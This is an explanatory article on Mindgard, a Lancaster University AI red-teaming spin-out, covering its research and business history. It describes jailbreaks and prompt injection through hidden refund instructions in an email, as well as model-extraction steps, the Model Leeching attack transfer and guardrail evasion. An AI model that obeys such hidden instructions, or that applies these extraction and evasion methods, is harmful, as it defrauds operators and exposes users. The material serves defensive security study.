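# Mindgard and British university spin-outs that sell AI security red-teaming

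## What AI security testing is, and what a university spin-out is

Mindgard is a British company that sells businesses automated attack testing of their AI systems. Researchers at Lancaster University founded it in 2022, and it now works from London and Boston. Its software sends hostile inputs to a customer's AI system and records which ones succeed. Mindgard also offers to find and defend the AI systems an organisation runs. Its customers include companies in finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming, semiconductors and healthcare, according to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*, which announced a $30 million investment in August 2026.

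This work is usually called red-teaming, which means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or the public to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. In automated red-teaming, software chooses, sends and scores the attacks, with little human work per attack.

A hypothetical online shop's chatbot illustrates the remaining terms. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. It runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The chatbot counts as an agent because it acts through tools (the order database and the refund system) as well as writing replies. The target is whatever a tester attacks, whether that is the model alone or the shop's whole application.

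### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A programmer can test a refund calculator by entering a £40 order and checking that it returns £40. The same input always gives the same output, so the test doesn't need repeating until somebody changes the code.

A language model can respond differently to the same input. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The same email might therefore get a refusal one time and a refund the next. Suppose a hostile email gets a refund one time in fifty. A tester who sends it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing no refund, and one who sends it a hundred times still has a 13% chance. An attacker who sends it a thousand times can expect about twenty refunds. Testers therefore repeat their attacks and report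 the share that succeeded. Reducing the randomness only partly solves the problem, because a slightly reworded email is a new input, and nobody can list every possible wording.

A deeper difficulty is that a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an old and well-understood attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. The cure is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never treat the contents of the box as a command. With a language model, the shop's application joins its own instructions ("refund faulty goods only") to the customer's email, and the model predicts the next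 token from the whole text. Researchers are training models to give priority to the operator's instructions, and developers can mark which parts of the text are data. David C regards these methods as adding a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. That is an expert's judgement, not a proof, but it is a sensible assumption for anyone about to connect a model to a refund system.

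Flaws in an AI model can also be harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. If the refund calculator gives the wrong figure, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, but if the model grants a refund because an email sounded official enough, there may be no faulty line. The behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which the shop cannot change, and it probably rents the model from another company. The shop can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, add a filter, remove some of its powers or wait for a better model. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary standard, requires developers to have contingency plans for risks that they cannot fix with an update. It also recommends that they treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A clean test result may mean little once the model has been replaced,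 which is probably one reason why companies sell this testing as a continuous service.

### Three flaws in one chatbot

A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for an abusive letter about a neighbour, and it refuses. The customer then asks for the letter as a speech in a play, and the chatbot writes it. No money or data has been lost, but screenshots of the exchange may embarrass the shop.

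A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Here the attacker emails a complaint about a broken kettle and claims, in white letters on a white background, that a manager has already approved a full refund. An employee who opened the email would see only the complaint, but the model receives both parts as text and may act on the hidden one. David C gives a similar example of a CV containing hidden instructions for a screening system to approve the candidate. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with special powers that somebody without those powers manages to steer. In this case, the sender could get the chatbot to issue a refund that the sender has no power to issue.

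The shop's product may also contain an ordinary software flaw. For example, the order page might check that a visitor has logged in but not that the order belongs to that visitor. Anybody who changes the order number can then read a stranger's address. The model plays no part in this flaw, and a programmer can fix it with one extra check, but a tester who only converses with the chatbot would never find it. For this reason, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which presents AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of the older computer-security practice, recommends that AI testers also examine a system's non-AI parts. Mindgard's founder, Garraghan, made a similar point in *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (2024), a review for the British government. He stressed that AI is still software and data running on computer hardware, so many established security principles apply to it. Ordinary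 software flaws can also combine with AI flaws. If the chatbot uses the same faulty order lookup, a hidden instruction in an email could make it fetch a stranger's address and send it to the attacker.

Garraghan classes a jailbreak as a more sophisticated form of prompt injection, and many people use the two terms loosely. The distinction is useful because the two attacks break different rules. The abusive letter breaks a rule that the model's developer set for everybody. The fraudulent refund breaks only the shop's rule, and no developer would train a model to refuse refunds in general, since issuing them is this chatbot's job. A model that is very good at refusing to write abuse could therefore still be easy to trick into issuing fraudulent refunds.

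The common defence against both attacks is a guardrail, a filter placed around a model to block harmful or hostile inputs and outputs. (The UK government uses the word more broadly, for any predefined limit on what an AI system does.) The shop might install one filter to screen incoming emails for signs of an attack and another to check replies before they go out. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. He also advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

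He puts more trust in fixed limits outside the model. Ordinary code in the refund system could refuse to pay out more than the customer spent, or to pay any card except the original one, whatever text the model produces. He also recommends a rule of thumb from an online discussion between two developers: when a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this would bar the shop's chatbot from approving any refund after reading a customer's email, which is the job the shop bought it for. The shop can either have an employee approve refunds or set a limit and accept some losses. A red-team test can help the shop estimate those losses before it chooses.

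### Security and safety

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their users from attackers. AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing harm, through misuse or through their own behaviour. The white-on-white email is a security problem because a thief is behind it and the shop loses money. If a parent asks whether a toy is suitable for a baby, and the chatbot says yes although the toy has small parts that come loose, that is a safety problem. Even a perfectly secure chatbot could make this mistake, because no attacker is involved.

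AI security and AI safety overlap when an attacker uses the system to cause harm. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a product review so that the chatbot, which reads reviews before answering, tells every parent that the toy is safe for babies. A security team would be concerned about the hidden instruction, which is called a prompt injection, and a safety team would be concerned about the danger to the child. A jailbreak also involves both, because a hostile user defeats a restriction that the developer added to prevent harm.

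AI red-teaming now covers both security and safety. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the practice as often concerned with the security of the underlying model, but increasingly also with provoking a model into undesired or incorrect answers. Lancaster University likewise credits Mindgard with finding both "security and safety issues" in well-known AI products. Testing for both is reasonable, but it makes a bare count of failures hard to interpret, because a flaw that enables theft and a prompt that makes a chatbot swear each count as one failure. A customer needs to know how many there are of each kind.

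### Where red-teaming comes from

Red-teaming was originally a military term for having some members of one's own side play the enemy. Accounts of why the colour is red differ. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) gives only the Soviet explanation, while *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) traces the colour to the standard symbols on military maps.

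Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems. Independent evaluators acted as attackers and reported the weaknesses that needed fixing. They had permission, which separates this work from crime, and the US standards institute NIST includes the word "authorized" in its current definition. Red teaming differs somewhat from penetration testing, in which hired experts look for holes in a system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) explains that a red team begins with a particular adversary and maps the weaknesses from that adversary's point of view. The shop would need different tests for a petty fraudster who wants refunds and a rival who wants the customer list.

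*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-teaming to AI, particularly to AI used for hacking and to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and data designed to make a model fail. The wider public heard of the practice only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that would have required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results with the US government. The order has since been rescinded.

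Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming lost part of its purpose when it was applied to AI. It began as a way to question a plan, ideally before anybody had carried it out, whereas most AI red-teaming looks for faults in a finished model. They think much of this testing can be automated, and they want it to continue as one part of a larger job. Their criticism applies fairly directly to automated products. Software that sends the shop's chatbot ten thousand hostile emails can measure how often it issues a refund, but does not assess whether a chatbot that reads strangers' emails should have been able to issue refunds in the first place.

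### What a spin-out is

A spin-out is a company founded to commercialise a university's research. In Britain the university usually owns the invention. Under Lancaster University's *IP Policy* (2019), the university owns inventions and software that staff create in their jobs, while students normally own theirs unless, for example, the university paid for the research or the work builds on a staff invention. A researcher reports an invention to the university, which can license it to an existing company or a new one. The university normally takes shares in a new company in return for the licence. Lancaster's stakes generally range from 8% to 19% and never exceed 25%, according to its *Response to Implementation Plan*. DSIT's *Independent Review of University Spin-out Companies* (2023) recommended 10% or less for companies based purely on software, which is often easier for a competitor to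 work around than a patented drug.

The founders and any early investors hold the rest. Under Lancaster's policy, the university and the inventors normally hold the same class of share, so that new investment dilutes them equally. If the university starts with 15% and the founders with 85%, and an investor then buys new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company, the university's stake falls to 12% and the founders' to 68%. A particular company's deal can differ from these general terms.

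## Attack research at Lancaster University, 2016 to 2026

### The group before ChatGPT

Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, is a professor of distributed systems. In Maddyness' *Secure your AI GenAI and LLMs with Mindgard* (2024), he recalls becoming interested in AI security in 2016, when he was already leading a research lab. He imagined AI becoming as common as operating systems, and reasoned that it would then attract attackers and that existing security tools might not cope. By his account, he spent the next four years working on the problem with a group of scientists and engineers.

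The group's work in those years went beyond security. Lancaster University's research records include Horus (2020), a program that allocates computers to deep-learning jobs, taking into account how the jobs slow one another down. *The evolution of distributed computing systems* (Lindsay, Singh Gill and colleagues, 2021) surveys the development of that field. An older Lancaster University staff profile, *Professor Peter Garraghan*, lists his subject as secure and sustainable systems at scale, including data centres and core network equipment. This background proved useful because an attacker can learn about a model from the hardware it runs on as well as from its answers.

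The group, now called the Secure AI Lab (SEAL), launched its website in May 2026. Garraghan runs it with Zhengxin Yu, a lecturer who also works on machine learning spread across many devices. SEAL Lab's *Our Team* lists ten doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher, and former members who left from 2019 onwards. Some of the students work on topics that have little to do with security, such as the energy that AI models use and equipment for national networks.

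Two of the students, William Hackett and Lewis Birch, are also founding engineers at Mindgard. Neeraj Suri, who wrote several of the papers with them, co-founded the company with Garraghan, according to Lancaster University's *Investment funding for Security Lancaster's secure AI spinout Mindgard*. The laboratory and the company are therefore not independent checks on each other. When a Lancaster paper reports that a type of AI system is easy to attack, several of its authors may have a stake in a business that sells tests for such attacks.

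### How to copy a model

The group's first attack papers are about model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. Suppose the online shop has built a model that sorts emails into refunds, deliveries and complaints, and rents it out to other shops. A rival who wants the same ability can send emails to the model and see how it sorts them, but cannot see inside it. The copying takes four steps:

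1. The rival gathers 10,000 emails and sends them to the shop's model.
2. The rival records the category that comes back for each one.
3. The rival trains a new model on these 10,000 pairs of email and category.
4. The rival sends 1,000 fresh emails to both models and counts how often they agree.

If the two models agree on 900 of the fresh emails, the copy has a fidelity of 0.90. Fidelity differs from accuracy. If the shop's model wrongly files angry delivery questions under complaints, a faithful copy makes the same mistake, and a copy that files them correctly has lower fidelity.

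*JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes this copying of behaviour from attacks that recover a model's parts, such as its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or its weights (the numbers set in training). A copy can save a competitor the cost of development, and attackers can also practise on it. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes stolen models as safe "training ranges", where attackers can look for weaknesses before attacking the original. Nobody monitors the copy, so thousands of failed attempts on it raise no alarm.

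### PINCH: which models are easy to copy?

In *PINCH*, Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues (2022) investigated why extraction attacks work well against some models and badly against others. Earlier researchers had mostly tested one attack on a few models, which made their results hard to compare. The team's software, also called PINCH, loads a target model, runs a chosen attack on it and records the result. They built 92 image-recognition models from 21 architectures and four image datasets, and used them to study three extraction attacks.

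One of the attacks followed the four steps above. It did best against an older architecture called DenseNet161, with these results:

| Pictures | Categories | Queries | Fidelity of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 10,000 | 0.95 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR100) | 100 | 50,000 | 0.52 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 80,000 | 0.29 |

Copying got harder as the pictures became more varied and the number of categories grew. When the team cut ImageNet from 1,000 categories to 10, fidelity rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

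Newer architectures were harder to copy. The lowest fidelity, between 0 and 0.18, came from a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Hackett and colleagues concluded that a complex architecture can in itself hinder an attacker, who needs so many queries and so much training that the effort may not be worthwhile. But the low fidelity may also be due to how the attack was set up. There are only ten digits, so a copy that guessed at random would agree with the original about one time in ten. A fidelity of at most 0.18 on such an easy task suggests that the copy had barely learned anything. The attack started from an untrained network, and a large transformer needs a great deal of data to learn from scratch. An attacker who started from a pretrained model might do much better.

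The two other attacks were designed to infer a model's architecture from traces it leaves in the hardware. They need access to the machine running the model, so they matter more on shared computers than for a model that customers reach over the internet. One measured activity in the graphics processor. Its fidelity reached 0.78 on one processor, but it failed against every model running in TensorFlow, a common software framework, and did poorly on newer architectures whose building blocks it could not recognise. The other monitored the main processor's memory cache and identified the right architecture family 84% of the time on one processor and 32% on another.

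The team also found that even an imperfect copy of a model can leak something about the people in the original's training data. They copied a model that recognised ten celebrities and another that recognised digits, then attacked the copies to reconstruct a typical picture for each category. The outline of the digits was clear after 500 queries to the original, and some facial features appeared after 10,000.

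The same attack could succeed or fail depending on the architecture, the software framework and even the processor. This finding was useful for a business because an owner could not know how exposed a model was without testing it. PINCH was also already fairly close to a product. It stored attacks as reusable settings, ran several at once, and had a browser page with drop-down menus and charts. The January 2023 version of the paper lists Mindgard as a second affiliation for Suri and Garraghan.

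### Model Leeching: copying one skill of ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared two months after the first version of PINCH, and the group turned to language models. In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues tried to copy one skill of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, answering a question about a short passage by quoting the answer from it. They used SQuAD, a public collection of about 100,000 questions with passages and correct answers.

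The researchers wrote a standard prompt asking ChatGPT for the exact answer in a fixed format, and software inserted each passage and question. After 48 hours and $50 in fees, they had 83,335 usable answers. The other 16,665 attempts ended in errors or unusable replies. The researchers trained six small language models on 76,130 of the answers and kept 7,205 for testing. For comparison, they trained each model separately on SQuAD's own correct answers.

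The best copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT on 73% of the test questions. On the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, agreement was 0.87. Both models were reading the same passages, and a passage usually contains one right answer, so much of this agreement did not come from copying. Training on ChatGPT's answers instead of the official ones raised exact agreement by at most about ten percentage points. The version of the best model trained on the official answers must therefore have matched ChatGPT on at least 62% of the questions.

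On the task itself, 75% of the copy's answers were exactly right, compared with 74% of ChatGPT's. The comparison models performed similarly to the copies, so a thief gains little by stealing a skill for which the correct answers are already public, and stealing makes more sense where no such answers exist. Birch and colleagues estimated that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600 for 100,000 answers, 72 times what they paid.

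The researchers then used their copy of ChatGPT to practise an attack on the original. The attack adds a false but well-formed sentence to a passage so that the model picks the wrong answer to a question about it. In one example, the passage reports a research centre's forecast that the Amazon rainforest could survive only three years of drought. The added sentence attributes a similar forecast, about an invented "Bezos forest", to an invented organisation. When asked who made the forecast about the Amazon, both ChatGPT and the copy named the invented organisation.

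The original form of this attack succeeded 28% of the time on the copy and 26% of the time on ChatGPT. The researchers then generated more variants and sent ChatGPT the ones that worked best on the copy. The success rate rose by 26% on the copy and by 11% on ChatGPT. If these figures are percentage points, the rate on ChatGPT went from 26% to about 37%.

Attacks prepared on the copy did transfer to ChatGPT, but they lost more than half of their added strength. It is less clear that the researchers needed the copy. The selected attacks also gained about 27% on a comparison model that had learned nothing from ChatGPT. They were probably exploiting a weakness that many question-answering models share, so an attacker could have practised on a free model instead. The paper reports no test of attacks selected on a free model, which would have settled the question.

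The experiment still supported a commercial argument for Mindgard's service, which measures the risks of adopting language models. In Lancaster University's announcement, *AI researchers expose critical vulnerabilities within major LLMs*, Garraghan said that businesses would have to think very carefully about "understanding and measuring" those risks.

### Copying commercial models in 2025 and 2026

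Both papers are now dated, since PINCH attacked image classifiers and Model Leeching attacked ChatGPT-3.5, which is several generations old. The basic method has lasted better. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark from October 2026, includes Model Leeching among the attacks that a defence should withstand.

Another attack in the benchmark, QEDKS, starts with only three questions, whereas Model Leeching originally needed about 100,000 ready-made ones. With a limit of 1,000 queries, QEDKS generates 498 more questions from templates and uses the remaining 499 queries to follow up on the target's answers. An owner who looks only for customers sending enormous numbers of queries would probably miss this smaller attack. Attackers can also copy more kinds of skill. *JudgeStealer* is about copying a model's ability to judge, and it cites LoRD, an earlier method designed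 for models tuned with human feedback.

Defences against model extraction are less certain to work. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the lack of formal assurance that they work as a research gap. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) says that protection against one type of attack may not help against another. RAND rates the difficulty of extraction as low to moderate where the owner has no safeguards such as access controls or query limits, and the consequences as high.

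These attacks copy a model's behaviour only on the tasks that the queries cover, so the results do not mean that a rival can copy a whole commercial model for $50. A thief who wants more skills has to pay for more queries. But copying one narrow skill may be enough to harm a company that has spent heavily on it.

### kNNGuard: a guardrail that needs no training

More recently the group has studied guardrails. In April 2025, Hackett, Birch and colleagues reported in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* that filters then on sale could often be evaded. They had told the vendors before publishing. In 2026 the laboratory and Mindgard proposed a guardrail of their own.

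Many guardrails are separate models that developers have trained on large sets of labelled prompts. If a shop starts selling medicines and wants its chatbot to refuse to give medical advice, developers have to collect new examples and train the filter again. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) avoids this retraining by using an existing language model unchanged. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Two prompts with similar wording can produce different activations if one is harmless and the other is an attack.

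To set up the filter, the shop supplies 50 prompts it wants to allow and 50 it wants to block. The software runs each of them through the model and stores the activations from several layers. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes the standard version, which reads nine evenly spaced layers and keeps only the activations at the prompt's last token.

When a customer's message arrives, the software runs it through the same model to decide whether to block it. At each of the nine layers, the software finds the 13 stored prompts with the most similar activations, called the "nearest neighbours". It weights each neighbour by 1 divided by its distance from the message, so closer neighbours count for more. The layer's risk score is the total weight of the neighbours from the blocked group divided by the total weight of all 13.

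With three neighbours instead of 13, for example, two might be from the blocked group, at distances of 0.2 and 0.5, and one from the allowed group, at 0.4. Their weights are 5, 2 and 2.5, so the risk score is 7 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.74. The software then averages the scores from the nine layers, giving more weight to layers that separate the shop's two groups of examples more clearly.

A second, much smaller model produces another risk score by comparing the general meaning of the texts. The software measures how far each score is from 0.5, the point of complete uncertainty. If one score is more than 0.1 further from 0.5 than the other, the software uses that score alone. Otherwise, it blends the two. With scores of 0.74 and 0.55, the distances are 0.24 and 0.05, so the software uses only the first. It blocks the message if the final score is above a chosen threshold.

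The researchers tested kNNGuard on six kinds of prompt: coding instructions, code outputs, medical questions, general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026) gives these averages for it and for two guardrails that did need training:

| Guardrail | F1 score | Combined error rate | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
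| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 455 ms |

The F1 score combines the share of blocked prompts that were bad with the share of bad prompts that the filter blocked. The combined error rate adds the share of good prompts wrongly blocked to the share of bad prompts let through, so 26.3% is not the share of all prompts that the filter got wrong. The figures for each trained guardrail cover only the kinds of prompt relevant to it, and Mindgard notes that the results are not fully comparable.

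kNNGuard's scores also varied widely across the six kinds of prompt. It scored 99.1% on coding instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical questions. If 87.4% is a simple average of all six, the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) must average about 77%. The filter is therefore much better at keeping a chatbot on its subject than at stopping people from deceiving it, which is the harder problem and the one that security customers care about most.

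kNNGuard's clearest advantage is that it is quick to set up. Preparing its 100 examples took about 8 seconds, while training a filter built on the same model took almost seven hours. That training used 13,854 prompts, and kNNGuard needed about seven minutes to prepare the same number, so it was roughly 60 times faster on equal terms. The rest of the saving comes from needing far fewer examples. A shop that discovers a new kind of attack could add examples of it to kNNGuard within hours.

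Ronchetti, who did not co-write kNNGuard, found in November 2026 that the method gets much worse on long prompts. He tested it with two small open models and measured AUROC, the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen bad prompt a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On harmful content, the part of kNNGuard that reads activations scored 0.74 for prompts of up to 256 tokens but only 0.55 for prompts of more than 1,000. The complete filter fell less, from 0.78 to 0.72, because its second model read only the opening of each prompt, where the harmful material in long prompts was usually evident.

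He also tested kNNGuard on a task outside the original six, detecting answers that a source document did not support. On this task, the complete filter's score fell from 0.99 to 0.56. The second model did not help because it processed only the first 256 tokens, which in the long prompts did not include the question or the answer.

Ronchetti attributes part of the problem to the stored examples. Activations drift as a prompt gets longer, so a long message resembles none of the short examples, good or bad. The last token also has to represent the entire text, and one dangerous sentence can get lost among thousands of harmless words. This could matter for prompt injections deep in a document, although Ronchetti did not test that case.

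Some of the repairs are simple and need no training either. Using a separate set of longer examples for longer prompts raised the complete filter's score on long harmful content from 0.72 to 0.89. The part that reads activations improved further when it took readings every 256 tokens instead of only at the end. Checking answers against long documents remained difficult, and the part that reads activations scored only 0.61 on this task even with longer examples.

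## From Lancaster laboratory to a company in London and Boston, 2022 to 2026

### An accelerator for academics

Mindgard became a company before its founders had finished checking whether anyone would buy the product. In April 2022 the Lancaster team began the Cyber Security Academic Startup Accelerator Programme (CyberASAP), a government-funded scheme that helps academics turn research into businesses. Companies House's *Company Overview for MINDGARD LTD (14120558)*, an entry in Britain's official register of companies, dates its incorporation to 20 May 2022. Garraghan and Neeraj Suri became directors that day.

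Innovate UK, the public agency that delivers the programme, set out the rules for Mindgard's year in *Cyber security academic startup accelerator programme 2022-23*. Applicants needed the support of their university's technology transfer office, which manages its inventions and licences. They also had to be free to spend at least two days a week on the project, which was a lot to ask of people with full-time university jobs. Innovate UK offered each team up to £32,000 for the first four months. The money went to the university and could cover only salaries, travel, accommodation and subsistence.

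The programme had four steps:

1. For two months, each team worked out what its product would do and for whom. It then pitched to a panel, which chose the teams that could continue.
2. Those teams spent two months finding out whether customers wanted the product, and then pitched again.
3. Innovate UK invited the most promising teams to apply for a second phase, with money to build a proof of concept.
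4. The finalists showed their products at a demo day in London.

About half the CyberASAP teams drop out between the first step and the third, according to *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025), which the consultancy RSM carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Mindgard was one of 15 finalists at the demo day in February 2023. A profile published a few weeks earlier, in Innovate UK Business Connect's *Cyber Innovation Series 2022/23* (2023), described a university team looking for investors so that the idea could "grow into a company" within months. By then the company had existed for eight months, though probably as little more than a legal shell.

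According to an early version of the sales pitch in the same profile, a thorough assessment of a company's AI took three or more specialists six to nine months, and Mindgard could do the work in 60 seconds. The profile includes no test to support this comparison. Software can send many attacks in a minute, but the specialists would presumably also spend some of their time finding out what the AI system was for and what it could damage.

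RSM estimated that each £1 spent on CyberASAP had led to £3.92 of investment in spin-outs, of which £2.74 would not have come without the programme. The second figure relies on a survey that few participants answered. RSM also warned that a few very successful companies can dominate such results. The investment totals roughly £40 million over eight years. If this includes Mindgard's first two funding rounds, worth about £9 million together, Mindgard accounts for more than a fifth of the total.

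The government has since decided to continue the programme. Computer Weekly's *Innovate UK cyber startup programme gets £10m funding booster* reports that the programme's graduates have raised about £47.4 million, 68% of it from private investors.

### What the university keeps

CyberASAP teams mentioned their own universities' policies and procedures more often than any other outside obstacle. DSIT found that these could reduce a team's motivation to continue after the programme. A spin-out usually needs the university's permission to use its founders' invention, so the two sides have to agree on a price.

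The university's shareholding is the most contested part of the spin-out deal. The government's independent review of 2023 recommended a stake of 10% or less for software companies, while Lancaster generally takes between 8% and 19%. For life-science companies, the review supported the range of 10% to 25% in the University Spin-out Investment Terms (USIT) guide, which university technology transfer offices and investors had written earlier that year to give negotiators a common starting point.

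A few percentage points in a university's initial stake can be worth millions of pounds when the company is sold. Suppose a company raises money three times, and new investors receive 20% of the company each time. A university that started with 10% would end with 5.1%, and one that started with 19% would end with 9.7%. If the company then sold for £100 million, those stakes would be worth £5.1 million and £9.7 million. The university can argue that it paid for years of research before any investor appeared. The founders can reply that they will do most of the work from now on, and investors worry that founders with too small a share will lose interest.

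Lancaster did not mention its stake when it announced Mindgard's three funding rounds. Endole's *Mindgard Ltd*, a profile compiled from Companies House records, lists Garraghan as the company's only "person with significant control" in December 2025. The term usually means somebody with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. The university and each of the other shareholders (there were 13 in total) therefore probably held a quarter or less.

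### London, then Boston

Mindgard's registered office was originally in Morecambe, a seaside town a few miles from Lancaster. In May 2023 it moved to Lime Street in the City of London, and Steve Street joined the board the same week. Street ran operations and sales, while Garraghan was both chief executive and chief technology officer.

The first big investment followed that summer. On 18 August 2023 IQ Capital, a venture capital firm based in London and Cambridge, gained a board seat and Suri left the board. The company announced the investment on 5 September. Lancaster University still described Suri as chief science officer then, but TechCrunch's *British university spinoff Mindgard protects companies from AI threats* reported in December 2024 that he was no longer with the company.

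| Announced | Amount | Led by | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | £3m | IQ Capital and Lakestar | None named |
| December 2024 | $8m | .406 Ventures | Atlantic Bridge, WillowTree Investments, IQ Capital, Lakestar |
| August 2026 | $30m | Album VC | Karma Ventures, .406 Ventures, Atlantic Bridge, IQ Capital, Lakestar |

Accounts of the company's founding have changed too. The 2023 announcement named Garraghan, Suri and Street as founders, while another Lancaster page names only the two professors. Mindgard's current website, *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents*, lists only Garraghan as founder. It also dates the first funding round to 2024, a year too late.

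Public bodies supported Mindgard before private investors did. Lancaster University lists Innovate UK among the company's supporters, along with two public funds for turning research into practical use. In 2023, Garraghan said that "key intelligence organisations around the world" were already using the product, but he did not name any, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

Mindgard began its move to America with its second funding round. .406 Ventures is based in Boston, and its partner Greg Dracon joined Mindgard's board on 17 December 2024. TechCrunch noted that many of Mindgard's likely customers were American. The company had just hired a head of marketing in Boston, but planned to keep research and engineering in London. Lancaster University's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises $8M to revolutionise AI security* also mentions a new head of product, Dave Ganly, who had worked at the American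 communications company Twilio.

Mindgard was still tiny, with 11 employees in its 2024 accounts, up from 5 the year before. TechCrunch counted 15 people in December 2024. Both figures could be right, because company accounts normally give an average for the year. Mindgard had £7.01 million in the bank at the end of 2024, up from £2.37 million a year earlier, and most of the increase presumably came from the new investors. Small companies can leave turnover out of their accounts, and Mindgard did, so the accounts don't show how much customers were paying.

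The management changed in 2025. Aaron Portnoy, who had run the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of software flaws from researchers, became head of research. In October Mindgard (2025) announced that James Brear would be chief executive and that Boston would be its US headquarters. Brear had run Swimlane, a company that automates security work, and two network-technology companies that other firms bought. Garraghan became chief science officer. Street left the board four days before the announcement.

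The $30 million (£22.2 million) round of August 2026 was a Series A, which usually means the first large round after seed funding. Lancaster University called it one of the largest Series A investments in a UK-based cyber security company. Mindgard intends to spend the money on product development, engineering, sales and marketing.

Claims about Mindgard's customers also grew, but they aren't quite consistent. Brear said in October 2025 that companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, had "battle-tested" the product. .406 Ventures' *Mindgard Raises $30M Series A* (2026) refers to deployment in many of the "Fortune 2000". But Mindgard's own timeline lists securing Fortune 500 "design partners", early customers who help to shape a product, as its 2026 milestone. Some of these companies may have tested the product in 2025 and signed up later. Without named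 customers or published revenue, it is hard to tell a trial from a company-wide contract.

### How British the company is now

The laboratory has stayed in Lancaster, where Garraghan is still a professor, directs its research and works with the doctoral students. The company's registered office and much of its management moved to London in 2023, and its leadership then became mostly American.

By December 2025 Endole listed five directors for Mindgard. Three were Americans living in the United States: Brear, Dracon and Tom Axbey, a software executive who had joined in April. The other two were Garraghan and a British company that represents IQ Capital. American firms led the last two funding rounds, and Mindgard announced the latest from Boston.

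Mindgard was still legally a British company. American investors often want a British start-up to create a US parent company to own it. The register showed no sign of this at the end of 2025, since Garraghan still personally had significant control of Mindgard Ltd. SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026) describes an independent company with headquarters in both Boston and London. The published staff figures do not divide employees by country, and the latest predate the Boston headquarters.

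Lancaster's head of research commercialisation, Jessica Wenmouth, presents Mindgard as an example of a company that can grow in the UK. That is fair for its research and, if the December 2024 plan still holds, its engineering, but less so for its leadership. Whether this matters depends on what Britain wanted from the investment. Engineers in London pay British taxes whoever runs the company, but an American board is more likely to choose Boston for its next expansion.

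Mindgard still relies on Lancaster in its marketing. In its 2026 funding announcement, it claimed to be underpinned by "the world's largest AI security lab" at the university, but did not say how it had measured the lab's size. The Secure AI Lab lists only ten doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher. The company may have been counting security researchers across the whole university.

### The deal over doctoral research

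TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that, under a deal with Lancaster, Mindgard would automatically own the intellectual property of 18 additional doctoral researchers over the next few years. Garraghan, who was announcing an investment at the time, said, "There's no company in the world that gets a deal like this." TechCrunch did not report the terms of the contract or what Lancaster received in return.

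Automatic ownership lets Mindgard use students' inventions without negotiating for each one. Lancaster's students normally own their inventions, so the company would otherwise have to check who owned a student's attack software and then buy or license it. The arrangement also reassures investors that no former student will later claim part of the product. It gives Mindgard a lot of research for its size, since the 18 researchers would have outnumbered its entire staff in December 2024.

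Lancaster presumably gains some funding, and any shares it holds become more valuable if the research improves the product. The students may get access to commercial AI systems that academics rarely see, and may go on to work at Mindgard, as Hackett and Birch did.

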